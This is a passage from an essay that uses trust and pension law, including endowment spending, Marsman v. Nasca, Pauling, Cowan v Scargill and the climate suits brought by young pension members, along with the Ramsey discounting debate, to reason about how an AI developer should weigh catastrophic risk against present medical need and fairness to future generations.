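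*CENTRY* (2026) expresses the idea as a formula. Its total budget B is the sum of the maximum risks allowed for a system's data, hardware and models, and the system's estimated risk R must satisfy R ≤ B. The organisation updates R as new evidence comes in. It must first check that the law allows the intended use, so staying within the budget would not excuse a prohibited system. The formula can show whether a steward has exceeded B, but someone still has to decide how large B should be.

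Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose common minimum standards based on expected yearly harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. They multiply the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower if only trusted users have access, and possibly higher if anyone can download the model. A steward could therefore stay within a limit by widening access to a model in stages instead of withholding it from everyone.

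They present their cyberattack figures only as illustrations, and found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. Numerical limits are also unusual elsewhere. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes existing definitions of intolerable AI risk as largely qualitative or based on capabilities, such as whether a model can carry out a certain kind of attack. A capability threshold is easier to test than a yearly probability, but it doesn't show how much danger several systems pose together.

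Many developers also judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that total risk can rise unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. For example, if ten models each add 0.05 percentage points to the yearly risk and each developer includes the earlier models in the baseline, every release looks minor while the total rises by half a percentage point. Separate budgets for each company would have a similar flaw, so the limit would have to cover all companies together. Ten companies that each used a 0.1 per cent allowance could together create a risk of about 1 per cent a year.

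### A risk earns no return

An endowment can spend money every year and stay the same size because its investments replace what it spends, but nothing replaces a lost chance of survival. Any constant yearly risk, however small, makes catastrophe almost certain over a long enough time. To leave humanity a real chance of lasting indefinitely, the yearly limit on risk would have to keep falling towards zero. If the limit started at 1 per cent and each year's limit were a tenth lower than the last, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 90 per cent.

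Because AI might also reduce other dangers, such as pandemics, the limit should apply to the total risk from all causes if anyone can estimate it. But this reduction would lower the risk only in later years and would not undo the risk humanity took when the steward released the system.

A fund can usually recover from overspending. If it paid out 2 percentage points more than its return for ten years, it would fall to about 82 per cent of its value, and paying out 1 point less than the return would restore it in about 20 years. Yale's endowment lost 46 per cent of its real value between 1969 and 1982, then regained most of the loss in three years. Yale's students may have suffered in the meantime, but the university survived to rebuild the fund, whereas extinction would leave nobody to make up the loss.

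The other weakness is that nobody can directly observe a yearly risk of extinction, whereas a trustee can read a fund's value in its accounts. If past survival were the only evidence, it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to rule out a yearly risk above 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Researchers have to rely on tests, models and expert judgement instead, and these can be very imprecise even for familiar harms. For example, Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime damage, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

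An error of that size would matter far more here. If a steward estimated the yearly risk at 0.1 per cent and it was really 1 per cent, the chance of surviving 50 years would be 61 per cent instead of 95 per cent. The steward might see no sign of the mistake before the catastrophe, whereas an endowment's trustees would see their fund shrinking. So the steward should compare the limit with a risk estimate towards the upper end of the plausible range, rather than with its best guess.

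The drafters' debate about the 7 per cent presumption suggests how to use such an uncertain number. A steward who exceeded the limit could be required to stop and give evidence to an independent body, but staying below it would not count as proof that a release was fair. If it did, a company might use its whole allowance even when another month of testing would remove much of the risk, with little harm to patients from the delay.

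## May capital be used up to save people who are ill or in need now?

A widow who receives £40,000 a year from a £1 million fund may need £70,000 a year for a nursing home. Many trusts let the trustee take the other £30,000 from capital, even if her grandchildren then inherit little or nothing. But the trustee must find out what she needs, what else could pay for it and what would be left. No one has a stronger need than people who are dying now. Under these rules, their need is a much stronger reason to release medical AI than to hurry to build the most capable general systems.

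### How American trustees spend capital on need

American trusts commonly let trustees spend capital on a beneficiary's "health, education, maintenance and support". The phrase is popular partly because a widow who is her own trustee can hold a power with these limits without making the whole fund part of her taxable estate. Courts usually read "support" to mean more than food and shelter, and often to mean the standard of living the beneficiary had before the trust began.

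The trustee in *Marsman v. Nasca*, a 1991 Massachusetts Appeals Court case, was much too stingy. Sara Marsman, a wealthy woman, died in 1971 and left about $65,600 in trust for her husband Cappy, a riding instructor. He would receive the income for life, and the trustee, her lawyer James Farr, could also give him capital for his "comfortable support and maintenance". The rest would later go to a trust for her daughter Sally and Sally's family.

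Cappy lost his job in 1972, and his total income the next year was $3,441. When he asked for money in 1974, Farr sent him $300 and told him to explain in writing why he needed it. Cappy never asked for capital again. Later that year his cheques bounced, and he gave Sally his house in return for her paying the mortgage, taxes and major repairs while he lived there. When he died in 1987, the trust still held more than $80,000, and Sally's widower told Cappy's second wife to leave the house.

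The court held that Farr should have looked into Cappy's finances himself. It relied on an earlier case in which trustees had defended small payments by saying they were saving for the beneficiaries' future medical needs. The judges in that case replied that possible illness in old age did not excuse "a persistent policy of niggardliness". Sally's widower kept the house, because he and Sally had paid for its upkeep and had done nothing wrong. But the court ordered the trust to pay Cappy's estate the amount he would have needed to keep it. Farr owed nothing personally, because the will, which he had drafted, excused trustees from liability except for wilful neglect or default.

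Sara's will told the trustee to consider Cappy's other sources of support. In *Boston Safe Deposit & Trust Co. v. Boynton* (1983), the Massachusetts Appeals Court said that a trustee should consider a widow's own assets before spending capital on her. Courts elsewhere have sometimes read a promise of support as a gift that the beneficiary can claim however rich she is, so much depends on the settlor's words.

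### The English power of advancement

In English law, section 32 of the *Trustee Act 1925* addresses a different problem by letting trustees pay capital early to someone who will, or may, receive it later. If a granddaughter stands to inherit £200,000 when the widow dies, the trustees could give her £50,000 now to buy a flat. The widow would lose the income on that money, so she must consent in writing. The payment counts towards the granddaughter's share, which the trustees cannot exceed. The limit was half the share until *Power of advancement*, a section of the Inheritance and Trustees' Powers Act 2014, removed the words "one-half of".

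Section 32 does not help the widow herself, because she has no share in the capital. Her trustees can give her capital only if the settlor expressly gave them that power. HMRC's *Capital Gains Manual*, the British tax authority's guide for its staff, therefore treats an express power to pay capital to someone with no other right to it as separate from section 32.

The High Court considered a power of this kind in *Albemarle John Cator & Ors v Ceawlin Henry Lazlo Thynn* (2026). The trustees of the Longleat estate could apply "the whole or any part or parts" of the capital for the benefit of the life tenant, the Marquess of Bath. They wanted to use it to let him add his second son to the beneficiaries, because the boy was probably excluded by having been born to a surrogate mother. The judge agreed that this would benefit the father, who felt a moral duty to treat his sons alike and would himself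 have to provide less for the boy.

"Benefit" in English law therefore covers more than need, though it has limits. The judge contrasted a 2006 case, *X v A*, in which a wife who had enough to live on wanted trust capital so that she could give it away, largely to charity. The court refused because she asked for more than she owned herself and the payment would not have spared her an expense.

The Court of Appeal considered a notorious misuse of a power of advancement in *Re Pauling's Settlement Trusts (No.1)* (1963). The bank Coutts held more than £70,000 on trust to pay a mother the income for life and then pass the capital to her children. With her consent, the bank could pay each child up to half of his or her share early. Her husband could not live within the family's income and persuaded the bank to make payments nominally for the children. Within six years more than £29,000 had gone,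 with nothing to show for it.

The bank spent £8,450 of two sons' money on a house in the Isle of Man, then let the parents take the house in their own names. The father mortgaged it for £5,000 and spent the loan. After he went bankrupt, the house sold for less than the mortgage. Another £1,000, supposedly for furniture, went into the mother's overdrawn account at the same bank, and the family bought almost no furniture.

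The Court of Appeal held that trustees may advance capital only if it benefits the person whose share they use, and that they must weigh this benefit against the other beneficiaries' rights. If they pay out money for a stated purpose, they can't leave the recipient free to spend it on anything and never check how it was spent. The judges were also troubled that the bank's interest as the mother's banker conflicted with its duty as trustee, since the payments reduced what she owed it.

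### A test for spending capital

No court has combined these rules into a single test, but together they suggest one. The trustee should establish that the need is real, which Farr never tried to do. If the beneficiary has cheaper means of meeting it, the trustee should normally use those first. The payment should match the need, as in *Marsman*, where the court awarded Cappy's estate the cost of keeping his house rather than the whole $80,000. The trustee must also consider what will be left for the others and, as *Pauling* requires, check that the money reaches its purpose. This test is more demanding than English law, which sometimes lets trustees pay for benefits that nobody strictly needs, but it suits an argument for speed that rests on need.

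The need is clear, since so many people die every day. A steward who delays a useful medical system without asking how many patients would suffer repeats Farr's mistake. But the test also requires evidence that the system would help those patients and that no safer option would be enough.

### What AI has done for patients so far

As of October 2026, the FDA, the American drug regulator, had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. The FDA expects to decide on it in early 2027. In two large trials, 69 to 71 per cent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on a placebo. That benefit is large, but AI's share of the credit is debatable. Nimbus, the company that found the compound in 2020, combined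 machine learning with physics-based simulation, and its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug".

Rentosertib, a drug for a deadly scarring of the lungs, is a clearer example because AI helped both choose the protein it blocks and design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 millilitres. But the trial was small and short, and *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, another review, treats the drug's effectiveness as unconfirmed.

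Insilico Medicine (2026), which developed rentosertib, announced in September that it had dosed the first patient in a larger trial. The trial will treat about 320 people for a year, and the main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that, with AI, the company went from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate in about 18 months, instead of the usual three to five years. The larger trial will therefore take roughly as long as the time AI saved.

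Other results are mixed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI drugs have tended to do better than others in first-stage trials, which mainly test safety. However, few have reached trials at all, and it cautions that the advantage may not last. One AI drug, for the nerve disease ALS, never got beyond an early trial. Enthusiasts also credit AI with work it did not do. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* criticises posts that present a cancer vaccine as an AI discovery. The vaccine's first trial began in September 2022, months before the launch of ChatGPT, and laboratory work had begun years earlier.

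These results are weak evidence about what AI can do now. Because drugs take years to test, current late-stage trials mostly reflect the AI of several years ago, and systems have improved greatly since then. The results are better evidence about how long patients have to wait after a drug is designed.

### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known forecast of faster medical progress is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He predicted that powerful AI would achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He defined powerful AI as millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, each able to work on its own for days or weeks. He expected it to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent or more and double the human lifespan to about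 150 years.

Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology, and that better scientists could make them much faster. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, but took another 25 years to see how to use it. He guesses that AI could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. He doesn't expect a century of progress in a single year, because cells and animals take time to grow and many experiments depend on earlier ones.

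He also thinks that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Statistics support him on this. To detect an improvement of d standard deviations, a typical trial needs about

n = 16/d²

patients in each group. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 per group, while a strong one with d = 0.8 needs only 25. The first mRNA vaccines against COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. Amodei thinks that even this was too slow and that about a year per drug would be compatible with his forecast.

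Stronger drugs would not remove every delay. A trial that follows patients for a year takes at least a year, and Amodei accepts that anti-ageing drugs will need new ways to measure progress, since ageing takes decades. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* distinguishes a drug's chance of success, now about 10 per cent when it enters trials, from the speed of the trial. AI might raise the chance of success without speeding up the trial. The article also argues that AI needs rich data from human studies before it can design much better drugs, so some of these slow studies have to come first.

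Faster AI still matters to patients even though new cures need years of trials. If every cure needs a discovery followed by six years of trials, a discovery that comes a year earlier reaches patients a year earlier, unless new drugs have to wait for volunteers, money or regulators. Trials weaken the case for speed mainly because they delay cures until too late for people who will die within the next few years, and the case seems so urgent because of those people.

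In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei explains that when he made his forecast, he was imagining a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks. He does not offer the forecast as a reason to neglect safety, and someone who quotes his list of cures to support a dangerous release leaves out a condition he attached to it.

### Two requests

A hospital might ask a steward to release a specialised system that designs drugs for scarred lungs. The need is specific, and researchers can check whether the drugs work. Because the system might also help someone design a poison, the steward can limit access to approved laboratories. Any harm will probably be limited and leave most of the capital intact. A steward who refused without a serious reason would look a lot like Farr.

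Someone else might ask the steward to hurry the most capable general system because it will eventually cure cancer. The need is just as real, but the steward can first try steps that don't risk a catastrophe. *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, an essay from June 2026, argues that medicine isn't yet making full use of the AI it already has, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and programs that match or beat radiologists at reading many kinds of scan. Governments could also pay for more trials or remove pointless paperwork, which Amodei himself blames for some of the delay.

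The two requests are not always easy to tell apart, because general systems already do medical work. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes laboratories using agents powered by Claude to analyse and annotate data, work that can make research take years. But because these laboratories are using an existing model, their success is a good reason to give more scientists access to it and a weaker reason to rush to build its successor.

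The general request is also hard to match to the need. About 10 million people die of cancer each year, so bringing a complete cure forward by one year would save at most about 10 million lives. Each extra 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk would cause an expected 8 million deaths among people alive today. Counting every life equally, hurrying would save more of them than it killed, in expectation, only if it added less than about 0.125 percentage points of risk. A steward who couldn't show that the added risk was this small would not be justified in hurrying, even before considering later generations.

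*Pauling* suggests a further difficulty. A company might justify a new model by the cures it will bring, then sell most of its capacity for writing software and advertisements. Those uses may be valuable, but patients' needs cannot justify their risk, just as the sons' need for a house did not justify paying their mother's overdraft. The company would also profit from the hurry, as the bank did when the overdraft fell. If a steward cites medical need as a justification, outsiders should be able to check how much of the extra capability goes to medicine.

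### Can need justify using everything?

An advocate of speed could reply that this understates the need, because cancer is only one disease and ageing will eventually kill almost everyone who is now old. If a general system could end deaths from every cause, much as in Bostrom's model, the living could accept nearly 0.8 percentage points of added risk to have it a year earlier. Trust law also gives this reply some support, because the court in *Marsman* condemned a trustee who protected the fund while the beneficiary was short of money. If the settlor put the widow's care first, the grandchildren have no complaint even when her nursing home fees use up the whole fund.

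I think the size of the need justifies more risk than a cautious steward might like, provided that the system would meet it and no safer one could. But a trustee's power to spend capital on the widow's support does not include a power to gamble with it. A trustee who spends the last £80,000 on a nursing home gets her £80,000 worth of care, while a steward who gambles on a general AI system may get nothing for today's patients and also destroy everyone's future.

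The trustee also needs clear words before using up the whole fund. The Longleat trustees had them because their deed mentioned "the whole" of the capital. Section 32, which applies unless the settlor says otherwise, limits each person's advance to that person's own share. People alive now may well own a share of humanity's future, but a steward who risks extinction to help them also risks everyone else's share.

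The advocate might answer that humanity has no settlor, so no words forbid the gamble either. That answer would fail for a trustee, who has only the powers that the trust or the law gives. For a steward, the question is moral, and the rule about clear words has less authority. The rule is still sensible for someone who controls what partly belongs to others, because without it stewards could give themselves unlimited power by pointing to a terrible enough need.

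English trustees who face a momentous decision can ask a court to approve it first. In the Longleat case, the High Court heard from a lawyer for the beneficiaries who might lose, then asked whether the trustees really held the opinion they claimed, whether reasonable trustees could hold it, and whether a conflict of interest had affected it. A company that wanted to take a large risk by releasing an AI system to help dying people might satisfy a judge on the first two points. It would find it much harder to satisfy the judge about the conflict of interest, since it would earn money from the release whether or not any patient recovered.

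## What have pension trustees done when a slow risk divides young and old?

Pension trustees have mostly responded to climate change by studying it, setting targets and publishing more about it. Young members in Australia, England and Canada have sued for more, but no judge in those cases has yet decided whether a fund's climate policy was fair to them. These disputes are a useful guide for a steward of AI because pension trustees already must pay benefits this month from money that also has to last for decades.

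### Why age matters

Suppose a woman of 80 and a man of 25 each have £10,000 in the same fund, and the trustees can choose between two portfolios. The first holds many coal and oil companies, and returns 6 per cent a year for 20 years before losing half its value as governments cut emissions. The second returns a steady 5 per cent a year. If the woman draws her money out over ten years, she gets £1,359 a year from the first portfolio and £1,295 from the second. At 45, the man has about £16,000 from the first and £26,500 from the second. The first portfolio therefore gives her an extra £64 a year but leaves him with about two-fifths less than he would have had in the second.

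Many funds instead promise a pension based on salary. The woman then gets the same amount either way unless the fund runs short. If it runs short later, the employer or younger members bear the loss, and the younger members may have to contribute more or accept smaller pensions.

A slow risk could also hurt members who have already retired. The Financial Markets Law Committee's *Pension Fund Trustees and Fiduciary Duties* (2024), a paper by English lawyers and pension specialists, warns that climate policy or markets may change suddenly and leave investors unable to get out of their investments. Trustees can sometimes put older and younger members' savings into separate portfolios, but the paper says that spreading investments more widely is unlikely to avoid a risk that affects the whole economy.

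### What the courts require

The leading English case on whose interests count is *Cowan v Scargill and Others*, which the High Court decided in April 1984. The miners' union had appointed some of the trustees of a pension scheme for miners. Led by the union's president, Arthur Scargill, they refused to approve an investment plan unless the fund stopped increasing its overseas investments and stayed out of industries that competed with coal. Sir Robert Megarry ruled against them. He said that trustees must act in the best interests of "present and future beneficiaries" and treat different classes of them impartially. Since the scheme existed to provide money, the beneficiaries' best interests normally meant their best financial interests. Protecting the coal industry might have helped working miners, but it offered too little to the many pensioners and widows who no longer depended on the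 industry.

Under *Cowan*, a 25-year-old member has the same legal standing as a pensioner, but the case does not settle over what period trustees should judge financial interests. In the example above, the coal and oil portfolio is the better investment over ten years but the worse one over thirty.

In *Edge and Others v Pension Ombudsman and Another* (1999), the Court of Appeal explained how trustees may choose between groups. The trustees of a scheme for industrial training boards had a surplus on which they would have had to pay tax. They used it to improve benefits for members still at work and to cut contributions from members and employers, but gave pensioners nothing. A member who had left complained, and the Pensions Ombudsman, an official who rules on such complaints, held that the trustees had not been impartial. He ordered them to run the scheme under its old rules and try to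 recover the missing contributions.

The High Court and then the Court of Appeal disagreed with him. According to CMS Law-Now's *Edge v Pensions Ombudsman 3* (1999), the appeal judges held that the duty of impartiality was just the ordinary duty to use a power fairly and for its proper purpose. Trustees may therefore favour one group if they consider what is relevant and ignore what is not. Lord Justice Chadwick compared this to how courts review public bodies, where a judge examines how officials reached a decision but does not remake it.

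The barrister Pollard reaches a similar view in *The Short-form 'Best Interests Duty'*. He thinks it misleading to tell trustees just to act in the beneficiaries' best interests, because the phrase draws attention to how things turned out and gives little help when a decision affects beneficiaries differently. He jokes that, taken literally, it might require a trustee to rob a bank for them. He would ask trustees to promote the purposes of the trust and be fair between groups of beneficiaries.

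Impartiality in a pension fund is therefore mainly a duty about how trustees reach a decision. They may give younger members less for a relevant reason, but they must consider those members' interests. The obvious weakness is that trustees could mention the young in their minutes and then do what they had already planned. Results still matter in extreme cases. In *Dennis*, the court held the bank liable for paying out income while the trust's buildings lost their value. But a young member cannot win merely by showing that another policy would have suited him better.

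### Climate change as a financial risk

Trustees who want to protect young members from climate change can do so on financial grounds, without arguing that saving the planet is part of their job. The Financial Markets Law Committee treats climate change as a financial factor wherever it may affect a fund's risks or returns. Trustees may have to consider rejecting short-term gains that endanger later returns, and it would be irresponsible to ignore climate change just because its effects are uncertain. But they have no duty to refuse every fossil fuel investment, and sometimes either choice is proper.

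In 2026 the British government tried to amend the Pension Schemes Bill to require trustees to have regard to official guidance on these points, according to the pension consultants LCP. The House of Lords defeated the amendment, as the law firm CMS reports, and the Bill became law in April without it. The Act also gives the government a reserve power over where schemes invest. Mondaq's *Mandation and pension scheme investment* points out that using this power would override trustees' ordinary investment duties.

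The government published draft guidance anyway on 5 November 2026. Conway's *Govt launches trustee fiduciary duty guidance consultation* reports that the draft encourages trustees to consider long-term risks that are hard to quantify, and to record the reasons for their decisions. Trustees may also consider how their investments could affect members' future living costs, if there is a credible financial link. This would help younger members most, because they would live with higher prices the longest. The draft names technological developments, as well as climate change, as factors that may matter financially.

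The pensions minister said on 23 November that the guidance created no new duties, protections or liabilities (UK Parliament, *Workplace Pensions*, 2026). An MP had asked what assessment the government had made of how people's savings would be affected if trustees chose lower-yielding investments because of systemic risk (risk to the whole economy). The minister replied that trustees would still make the decisions, but gave no estimate of the effect. The final version of the guidance is due in early 2027 (Slaughter and May, *Pensions Essentials*, 2026).

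### Three lawsuits

Mark McVeigh was 23 when he sued the Retail Employees Superannuation Trust (REST), an Australian pension fund, in 2018. He could not draw on his savings until 2055, and he complained that the fund had not told him enough about climate risk or managed it properly. The two sides settled in November 2020. The Canada Climate Law Initiative's review *Canada Pension Plan Investment Board sued by beneficiaries* (2026) reports that REST agreed to identify, measure, manage and disclose the financial risks of climate change. Because the case settled, no court ruled on what REST owed its younger members.

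In England, two academics, Ewan McGaughey and Neil Davies, sued the directors of the company that runs the Universities Superannuation Scheme, partly because it had, they said, no adequate plan to get out of fossil fuels. They needed a court's permission to sue on the company's behalf. The High Court refused it in 2022, and the Court of Appeal dismissed their appeal in July 2023. The judges held that the claim did not meet the conditions for suing in the company's name, so the rulings did not establish that the scheme's investments were fair to young members.

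The Canadian case addresses fairness much more directly. On 27 October 2025, four young people sued the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, which invests the pension contributions of more than 22 million people. Shift, a group that campaigns for the claimants, says in *Legal Challenge to Protect CPP from Climate Risk* that their benefits will start between 2058 and 2069. They allege that the board's models badly underestimate climate damage and that it is gambling with their pensions by investing in oil, gas and coal. They want the court to declare that the board has breached its duties, and they are not asking for money. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Canadian pension fund sued over alleged climate risk management* describes the case as the first in the world to focus on impartiality between generations.

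CPP Investments replied that it already considers climate change where it matters financially and manages the fund in the best interests of contributors and beneficiaries. But at a hearing on 12 November 2026, it argued that it owed them no fiduciary duty, according to Shift's *Protect our pensions* (2026). A week later, *CPP Investments Claims No Direct Fiduciary Duty* (Brezden, 2026) reported that it had asked the judge to dismiss the case. Its statements about best interests and fiduciary duty are compatible if Parliament told it to serve those interests but left the government, not contributors, to enforce this. If the judge agrees that it owes no fiduciary duty, the court may never consider whether the investments are fair.

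### What has changed so far

These cases have probably changed what funds publish more than what they own. In August 2026, CPP Investments released additional climate information. Shift's *CPPIB’s climate disclosure shows a snapshot without a strategy* (2026) calls this a small but welcome improvement that appears to be a response to the lawsuit. Shift is not a neutral source, and the timing alone does not prove that the lawsuit prompted the release. The board had dropped its commitment to net-zero emissions in May 2025, according to Shift in Future of Good's *4 youth taking Canada Pension Plan to court*.

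British rules similarly require more reporting than action. Larger schemes must set a climate target and report their progress, but they do not have to meet the target, according to evidence submitted to the UK Parliament. A published target shows that trustees have thought about the risk, but not that they invested differently or that younger members will get better pensions. Better pensions would be very hard to prove, because one of the Canadian claimants cannot draw a pension until 2069, and even then nobody will know exactly what another policy would have paid.

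### Loyalty and the limits of one fund

A trustee who pursues climate aims may also break the law. Bryan Spence, a pilot, sued American Airlines over its staff retirement plan, and in January 2025 a federal judge in Texas ruled that the company had breached its duty of loyalty. It had let the environmental and social aims of BlackRock, an investment manager, influence the plan, when the law required it to act solely in members' financial interests. The judge did not find the company imprudent, because it had followed standard industry practice. Later that year he awarded no damages, because Spence had not proved that the plan lost money.

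CCLI contrasts *Spence* with *Utah v. Micone*, in which the same federal court, at about the same time, upheld a rule that lets trustees consider the economic effects of climate change. The two rulings are fairly easy to reconcile, though CCLI sees them as conflicting. Trustees may respond to climate change as a threat to members' money, but they may not use that money to serve someone else's cause. *Spence* also shows that careful procedure does not excuse a trustee who acts for the wrong purpose.

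The other objection is that a single fund can do almost nothing about the climate. Suppose a fund gives up £10 million a year in returns by pressing companies to cut emissions, and this saves the world £100 million a year in climate damage. If its members own one ten-thousandth of the world's wealth and share the savings in proportion, they get back only £10,000 a year, so they lose nearly all of the £10 million even though the world gains far more. They would break even only if a thousand similar funds did the same. The British draft guidance suggests that schemes work together on risks that none can manage alone, but a fund would still save money by letting the others pay.

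This objection is strong against using a pension fund to slow climate change, but much weaker against protecting the fund from it. Trustees can sell their stake in a coal company before its value collapses, and younger members' pensions will be safer even if the coal is still burned. A leading AI developer's own decisions, by contrast, may create or reduce the danger. Rivals may limit its influence, but it cannot assume that its effect is as small as one pension fund's effect on the climate.

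### What an AI steward could borrow

Before a major release, a steward could record who would benefit, who would bear the risk, and what safer options it had rejected. The record should separate people who are ill now, young people and people not yet born, because calling the release good for humanity hides any conflict between them. The record would be of little use if the decision had already been made. An independent reviewer should be able to ask which finding would have led the steward to delay. A steward who cannot name one has probably not considered the matter properly.

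The Canadian claim also shows why the choice of scenarios matters. According to CCLI, the claimants say that CPP Investments models climate change as a minor risk even if warming goes well beyond international targets. A steward that tested only an AI system's first two years could miss a gradual loss of human control over the next thirty. It should study some bad long-term outcomes even when it cannot estimate their probability reliably. The Financial Markets Law Committee gives trustees similar advice, because figures become more speculative the further ahead trustees look, and a risk can be serious even without a figure.

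A steward should not design its policy around the median person. In a fund with five members aged 25, 30, 60, 75 and 80, the median member is 60 and will probably die before 2060, so a policy that suited her perfectly could ignore everything the two youngest need after that year. The old and the young would also choose different dates for launching superintelligence, and even a survey of everyone alive would leave out people born later.

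These lessons apply only partly to future generations, because pension members of every age already exist. Chloe Tse, one of the Canadian claimants, cannot draw her pension until 2066, but in 2026 she could speak outside the court and have lawyers argue for her inside it. People not yet born can do neither, so someone would have to represent them. The English and Canadian disputes suggest that this representative would need a clear legal right to challenge the steward, since even living members have struggled to get a court to decide whether they were treated fairly.

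## Do later people count for less because they come later?

A pension fund that owes a member £1,000 in 2066 needs only about £307 today if it expects to earn 3 per cent a year after inflation. That doesn't mean she matters less than a pensioner who draws £1,000 this month. Economists discount later benefits because they come later, because later people will probably be richer, because the benefits may never arrive, and because money can earn a return in the meantime. Lateness alone is a poor reason for a steward to give anyone less weight. The other three reasons can justify discounting some benefits, but they don't make a later person's life less valuable.

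### The Ramsey formula

Most economists start from a formula that bears the name of Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who published the theory behind it in 1928:

r = δ + η × g

The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which the weight of an extra pound of consumption falls with delay. Pure time preference, δ, is the rate at which the weight of welfare falls only because it comes later. Consumption per person grows at rate g, and η measures aversion to inequality, or how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. Growth discounting is η times g.

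In *Discounting*, Heal distinguishes the discount rate for welfare, δ, from the rate for consumption, r, which can be very different. If δ is zero, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and η is 1.5, then r is 3 per cent, and an extra £100 in a century counts for about as much as £5 today. The welfare of people living then still has full weight, but a century of growth at 2 per cent would make them 7.2 times as rich as people today, so an extra pound would do them only about a twentieth as much good.

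Pure time preference gives welfare itself less weight the later it occurs. At 1 per cent a year, a person living 500 years from now has 1/1.01^500, or about 0.7 per cent, of the weight of a person living today. Saving one life now would count for more than saving 140 lives then.

The model behind the formula depends on several simplifications, which Greaves explains in a survey of the debate. For example, it usually treats everyone alive at the same time as equally rich.

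### Stern, Nordhaus and the experts

The best-known dispute about these numbers concerns climate change. In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern called for large, early cuts in emissions. He set δ at 0.1 per cent, η at 1 and growth at about 1.3 per cent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. William Nordhaus, an American economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, favoured more gradual cuts. In 2007 he used a δ of 1.5 per cent, an η of 2 and growth of about 2 per cent, which gives 5.5 per cent. To prevent $1 trillion of damage a century from now, it would be worth spending up to about $249 billion today at Stern's rate, and about $4.7 billion at Nordhaus's.

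Stern discounted future people's welfare by 0.1 per cent a year, only because humanity might not survive. He did not discount it for coming later. Nordhaus thought the discount rate should match what people actually earn on their investments, because a society that spends money on the climate gives up those earnings.

Discounting later people's welfare explains only part of the disagreement between Nordhaus and Stern. If Nordhaus had used Stern's δ and kept his own figures for η and growth, his discount rate would have been 4.1 per cent and the justified spending about $18 billion. So two people could agree that everyone's welfare counts equally, whenever they live, and still differ by a factor of 14 about how much to spend.

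In 2018, Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje published a survey of about 200 economists who study discounting. The median discount rate they recommended was 2 per cent, and 92 per cent were comfortable with some rate between 1 and 3 per cent. Their median figure for pure time preference was 0.5 per cent, but the most common answer was zero. The same team later surveyed philosophers, and reported in 2023 that the two groups supported similar climate policies for different reasons.

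This agreement is less helpful for decisions about AI. If two experts both set η at 1, one might reach a 2 per cent discount rate with no pure time preference and growth of 2 per cent, and the other with a pure time preference of 1 per cent and growth of 1 per cent. They would discount money for later people identically. But if a catastrophe threatened people 500 years from now, the first expert would give those people's lives full weight and the second less than 1 per cent of it.

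### The case against pure time preference

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that, from a universal point of view, "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. According to Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, most moral philosophers now agree that the discount rate for later enjoyments should be zero. CETEx's *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting*, written for a British review in 2026, also recommends a rate of zero.

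In *Energy policy and the further future* (1983), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that discounting for lateness seems reasonable because lateness often goes together with things that do matter, such as a lower probability or greater wealth. A steward should count those things directly, because they do not always go together with lateness. In a 1992 paper, Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen compared time with distance. Nobody thinks that a death matters less for every mile between us and the victim, even though we often know less about what our actions will do far away.

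Pure time preference also disadvantages young people who are already alive. *"Future generations" are already here* (2012), a Crooked Timber blog post, points out that generations overlap, so discounting later welfare gives an older person's whole life more weight than a younger person's. At 3 per cent a year, a person's life counts about twice as much as the life of someone born 25 years later. A pension trustee who applied this rule to members aged 50 and 25 would struggle to claim impartiality.

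Ramsey himself had discounted the distant future in a talk to the Apostles, a private Cambridge society. Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, is entirely convinced by the explanation that Ramsey was giving his personal discount rate in the talk, while his 1928 paper was about how much a society should save. In *Re Whiteley*, English judges similarly distinguished investing for oneself from investing for others. Someone may therefore care less about her own later years, as Bostrom's model allows, but she can't apply that impatience to other people's lives when she acts as their steward.

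### Closer ties to nearer generations

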